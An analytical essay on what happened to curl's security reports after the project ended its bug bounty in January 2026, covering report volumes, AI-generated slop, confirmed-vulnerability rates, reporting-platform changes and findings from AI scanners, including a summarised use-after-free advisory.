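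Log4j's programme continued, and the project's security page still mentioned the YesWeHack bounty in autumn 2026. By spring 2026 the programme had received 140 reports and produced 10 CVEs, according to Karwasz's *Lessons from Log4Shell*. The first 32 reports had led to three published vulnerabilities, so the other seven came from the next 108 reports or from older ones then still in progress.

A paying programme could therefore keep finding flaws through a flood of reports. That doesn't show that the payments were necessary, and by autumn some discoveries no longer involved outside researchers. The Apache Software Foundation itself found at least three flaws in Log4net with an AI scanner from Anthropic. The reports also put a strain on Log4j, where two active maintainers were doing most of the work and Karwasz called the risk of burnout real.

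The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Security Resources* notes that a number of other bug bounty programmes closed around the start of April 2026 because AI-generated reports had forced them to rethink how they worked.

### From July 2025 to January 2026

On 14 July 2025, Stenberg raised the idea of dropping the reward and wanted to spend the rest of the year evaluating it. The team discussed it briefly that day and more or less agreed to wait a few months. On the mailing list, Stenberg (2025) wrote that the bounty had possibly served its purpose. Monnerat suggested leaving HackerOne, which he felt advertised the rewards too much, and going back to email. Stenberg preferred GitHub, partly because filtering spam from the mailing list was already a nuisance.

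Four weeks later he saw no improvement, only "a rather intense flood of rubbish". Stenberg (2025), in *A future off HackerOne?*, set out a plan in three steps:

1. Leave HackerOne around September and take reports on GitHub, in the hope of controlling users better.
2. If that did not help enough, drop the rewards, at least temporarily.
3. If that did not help enough either, add some friction, such as a contract or a deposit.

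He wrote of the second step, "I suspect that it won't change things much." He had also asked the Internet Bug Bounty whether curl could stay in the scheme without using HackerOne, but had not yet received an answer.

September passed and curl made no change. Stenberg later told RedMonk that you cross your fingers and hope things will somehow get better. Instead, the number of reports rose through the autumn, and 2026 began "even more crazy than ever before". Another burst of reports came in the second week of January, and on January 14 he proposed ending the bounty, which the team had been considering for six months.

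Two days later, he explained that the main goal was to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports, "AI generated or not". In the RedMonk interview he still expressed doubt, calling the closure an attempt that might not work. He argued that projects should try different things and learn from each other.

curl ended up taking the first two steps of the August plan at once, because it stopped paying and left HackerOne on the same day. Taking them separately could have shown which one made a difference. The project reversed the move to GitHub on 1 March but did not bring back the rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again*. It never got as far as a deposit, and by April he no longer considered slop a problem, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

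## What happened to the numbers after payments stopped

In the ten months after curl stopped paying bug bounties, reports invented by AI almost disappeared, and the share of reports confirmed rose from below 5% to about 15%. The number of reports fell in February 2026, but by April it was about double the 2025 rate, and in one October week about ten arrived every day. By 5 December curl had published 69 vulnerabilities that year and had 19 more ready, for a total of 88, compared with 87 confirmed during the entire bounty program. It is hard to tell how much of this came from ending the payments, because curl changed its reporting platform on the same day and AI tools improved within weeks.

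### Where people sent reports

curl changed its reporting channel when it ended the bounty, and several more times during the year:

- From 1 February it took reports privately on GitHub.
- From 1 March it took them privately on HackerOne again, still without rewards.
- From 1 July to 3 August it took none.
- From 26 October it handled Low and Medium flaws in public on GitHub and kept only High and Critical ones private on HackerOne.

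Curl received eight reports during the month it took them through GitHub, and one was a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. That is about two a week, down from nearly nine a week in the first half of January and roughly the same as in early 2025, when curl still offered rewards. New reports came in as soon as HackerOne reopened, and Stenberg felt that people had been holding them until then.

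The July break was a rest after about four months of what Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, called "huge pressure". Customers with support contracts could still get help, but everyone else had to wait. *What the bliss taught us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) says one person sent a report to Stenberg's private address anyway, and he ignored it.

The October change followed a weekend when Stenberg tried to catch up on old reports while about ten new ones arrived each day, as he described in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). The team hoped outsiders would help it judge reports and check fixes, and in return accepted that attackers would learn about minor flaws somewhat earlier. Stenberg thought someone was unlikely to post a high-severity flaw in public by mistake, since researchers almost never understate what they have found.

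Handling reports in public makes individual decisions easier to check. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that a maintainer first tags each report "ASSESS" and later replaces that tag with "LOW", "MEDIUM" or "NONE", and that anyone can argue for a different verdict. "NONE" covers reports with no security risk or a risk too small to count as Low.

Totals have become harder to establish. In *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg counted more than 50 reports on GitHub since the change. He had also copied 45 findings from a single AI scan into the same tracker, and it is unclear whether his count includes them. If it does, only a few reports may have come from anyone else.

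### How many reports arrived

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 January | 20 | Yes |
| February | 8 | No |
| Week ending 11 April | 7 | No |
| May and early June | more than one a day | No |
| July | none accepted | No |
| 3 to 8 August | 7 | No |
| Several days from 17 October | about 10 a day | No |

The April row comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, and the August row from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* still counted more than one report a day at the start of June.

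The figure for May fits the earlier yearly counts. Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Twice the 181 reports of 2025 is 362 a year, or about one a day. Four to five times the 86 reports of 2024 is 344 to 430 a year, or 0.9 to 1.2 a day.

Reports arrived much less steadily after the summer. The team had feared a flood of reports when it reopened on 3 August. The first came within 30 minutes, but only six more followed that week. A week later Stenberg still called the frequency "rather low". By early September the team had an "extensive queue", mostly from the AI security company Aisle, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*.

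Stenberg had meant the closure to reduce the load on the security team, but the load grew. In May he was spending almost all his days on the queue, and his wife raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he puts the work at "hours to days per issue" and adds that better reports take more time. The team is done with a fake crash once somebody has disproved it, but for a real flaw it also has to work out when the mistake entered the code, write a fix and prepare an advisory.

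### Slop went away, but many reports were still no use

Some slop still arrived in the GitHub inbox within two weeks of the closure, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. It faded after the return to HackerOne in March. In October Stenberg described slop reports as "practically gone" since the spring, although in mid-August the team had banned someone who, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, seemed to have been "grossly misled by his AI". Stenberg has mostly described the decline in words, so it is hard to compare with the 20% for 2025.

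People kept using AI after the payments stopped. Stenberg wrote in October that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. The "slop" label could therefore now apply to any false report.

Roughly 42% of reports still identified neither a vulnerability nor a bug. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of ordinary bugs at about 43% earlier in the year, and another 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities. At one report a day, the remaining 42% comes to about 150 a year. In 2025 the share was 67% up to 1 August, which would mean about 120 over the full year. On this rough estimate, the number of useless reports did not fall, although their share did.

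Many of these reports probably described something real. Duplicates have become common because several people run the same tools on the same code, and other reports only point out unclear documentation. That would explain how the team can reject so many reports and still say the slop is gone. A duplicate of a real flaw takes less effort to dismiss than an invented crash, since the team has already done the analysis.

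### The confirmed rate recovered

daniel.haxx.se gave the rate of 15% to 16% in April, only seven weeks after the return to HackerOne, so it rests on perhaps 50 reports. Single weeks fit it well enough: in one week of April and again in the first week of August, the team confirmed one report out of seven.

The number of published flaws suggests that the spring rate may have been higher. curl published eight vulnerabilities on 29 April, according to daniel.haxx.se (2026), and 18 on 24 June. If one report arrived each day from 1 March to 24 June, those 26 flaws would be 23% of about 115 reports. The true rate was probably somewhat lower, because slightly more than one report was arriving each day by May and at least one flaw came from a scan with Anthropic's AI model Mythos.

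Reports also became more useful overall. About 58% of reports in 2026 identified a confirmed vulnerability or an ordinary bug, compared with 35% over the programme's first six years, and ordinary bugs accounted for most of the increase.

### As many vulnerabilities as in the whole bounty

| Release | Vulnerabilities published | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | 6 | 6 |
| 11 March | 4 | 10 |
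| 29 April | 8 | 18 |
| 24 June | 18 | 36 |
| 2 September | 9 | 45 |
| 14 October | 24 | 69 |
| 9 December (planned) | 19 | 88 |

The total of 45 matches the year-to-date figure in *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). The October number comes from *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), and the December one from *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). curl had published only nine in all of 2025. Forecasts for 2026 were repeatedly too low. In April, Stenberg expected closer to 50 for the year. In late May, the project estimated 55, and by mid-September Stenberg doubted that the total would stay below 80.

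The margin of one over the bounty's 87 means little, because the two totals count slightly different things. The 2 September release also included a CVE for wcurl, a companion tool, which isn't in the table. curl published the six January flaws while the bounty was still running, and most of them are probably among the 87. Without those six, the total is 82 in the ten months since payments stopped, compared with 87 in almost seven years of rewards. Some of the 82 came from scans curl asked for.

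The new flaws are less serious on average. Of June's 18 flaws, four were rated Medium and 14 Low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Curl's official list shows one Medium and eight Low flaws for September. In total, 22 of the 27 (81%) were Low, compared with about half of those found through the bounty.

Many of the flaws were already in the code when bounty hunters were searching it. One of June's dated from March 2001, and all nine of September's were there before the programme closed. Part of the increase therefore comes from working through old mistakes and is weak evidence about whether curl's newer code is getting worse.

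### The first High flaw in three years

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that became CVE-2026-92392, the first that curl had graded High since October 2023. Tong found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking important open-source software. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

The flaw is a use-after-free, which means that a program goes on using a piece of memory after giving it up. libcurl keeps a record of each transfer in memory, and over HTTP/2 several transfers can share one connection. In the simplified account by Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, an attack works like this:

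1. curl starts uploading data to a malicious server.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
3. The application deletes its record of the transfer, while libcurl wrongly keeps a reference to it.
4. As libcurl shuts down, it downloads more data from the server into the memory where the record used to be.
5. It treats this data as the old record and follows an address inside it, which lets the server run code on the victim's machine.

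The team did not rate the flaw Critical because an attack depends on so many conditions. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the server must have a valid certificate, and memory has to line up in a way that differs between systems. Even then, there is room for only about 23 bytes of the attacker's code. Stenberg thought a crash was the most likely result.

Nobody paid for the report, which would have earned $4,660 at the bounty's last rate. A week before the release, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced this flaw and 21 less serious ones, and two more were added before publication.

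### A low rate from accurate reports

The curl team was impressed by that find and asked to join OSS Scanner at the end of October. Early on 5 November, the team received an automated email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. Anthropic had rated one Medium and the other 44 Low. The package also contained 23 findings labeled as ordinary bugs, which the team set aside for later.

| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
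|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

curl considered all five vulnerabilities Low severity, including the one described as Medium. The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

The confirmed rate of 11.1% is below both the 2026 average and the almost 13% of 2024. But 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to something that curl needed to fix, compared with only a third of reports in the first seven months of 2025. The rate was low here because the scanner, though good at finding mistakes, was bad at judging whether they posed a security risk. Earlier low rates meant that the team was reading a lot of nonsense.

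curl's stricter standard for Low vulnerabilities also affects the result. Stenberg complained in October about AI models that invent strange combinations of options which no real program would use, or which fail every time, so that any developer would notice. Two more confirmed findings would have lifted the scan's rate to 15.6%, the level of the spring. If the team had classed just two of the 36 bugs differently under its earlier standard, the scan would have looked no worse than an ordinary batch of reports.

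The findings were still a burden, so Stenberg spread them over several days to spare his colleagues. On 18 November, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing. He suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the results stayed this trivial. Another 25 arrived in the first week of December, all rated Low, and the team postponed them until after the release.

### What caused the change

February's drop in reports could have come from the end of payments or from the move to GitHub. The closest thing to an experiment is curl's return to HackerOne without payments, after which reports picked up at once. The platform probably mattered more, because if most people had stayed away in February for lack of money, they should have stayed away in March too.

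Some of the people who came back may not have known that the rewards had ended, which weakens that inference. But they cannot have been mistaken for long, because by 13 March nobody who sent a security report had questioned the lack of a reward, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, and the number of reports kept growing for months.

The cause of the decline in slop is harder to identify. Ending the payments may have had a delayed effect, as people hoping for easy money learned there was none. But better AI tools would also reduce slop, even if people kept submitting AI answers without checking them. Stenberg dates the start of the better reports to around March, about a month after the payments ended, and it is not possible to tell from curl's figures alone how much each explanation contributed.

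Other projects offer better evidence, because curl's decision cannot have changed the reports sent to them. In April Stenberg asked on social media whether maintainers elsewhere had seen the same rise in report quality and volume. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Git, the Linux kernel and Python, said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed nothing had less reason to answer, but it still points to a shared cause. His October slides list similar jumps at large companies in spring 2026. Chrome fixed 127 security flaws, up from 30, and Apple fixed at least 52, up from 20.

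Stenberg's remark that curl had "changed nothing" is not literally true, since the project had just abolished its rewards and switched platforms twice. But he evidently did not think those changes explained the improvement.

Publicity probably added to the volume. In May Stenberg reported that Mythos had found just one vulnerability in curl. His post set off a wave of research and a flood of reports, according to AISLE (2026), which sells a competing tool and had reason to stress how much Mythos had missed. Reports were already arriving at twice the 2025 rate before that post. The curl project's own announcements also prompt reports. Whenever it publishes a batch of fixes, researchers feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby.

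Reports rose from about one a day in August to about ten a day in October, while the reward stayed at zero. Other factors can therefore increase reports tenfold, which is another reason not to infer much about the effect of money from the one-month drop in February.

After payments stopped, people sent curl more reports than ever, and those reports contained far more real flaws than those from any year of the bounty. daniel.haxx.se (2026) noted as early as March that ending the bounty had "not stopped people from finding vulnerabilities in curl". Real flaws still came in, as Stenberg had hoped in January, although many were found by Aisle and Anthropic, which both gain publicity from finding them. The counts do not show whether the independent researchers who had earned most of the bounty carried on for free.

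The numbers also don't show what would have happened if curl had kept paying. Even more people might have sent reports if they had the same tools and could earn about $500 for each flaw rated Low. At its last bounty rates, curl would have paid about $23,800 for the 27 flaws published in June and September, more than it had typically paid in a year and a half.
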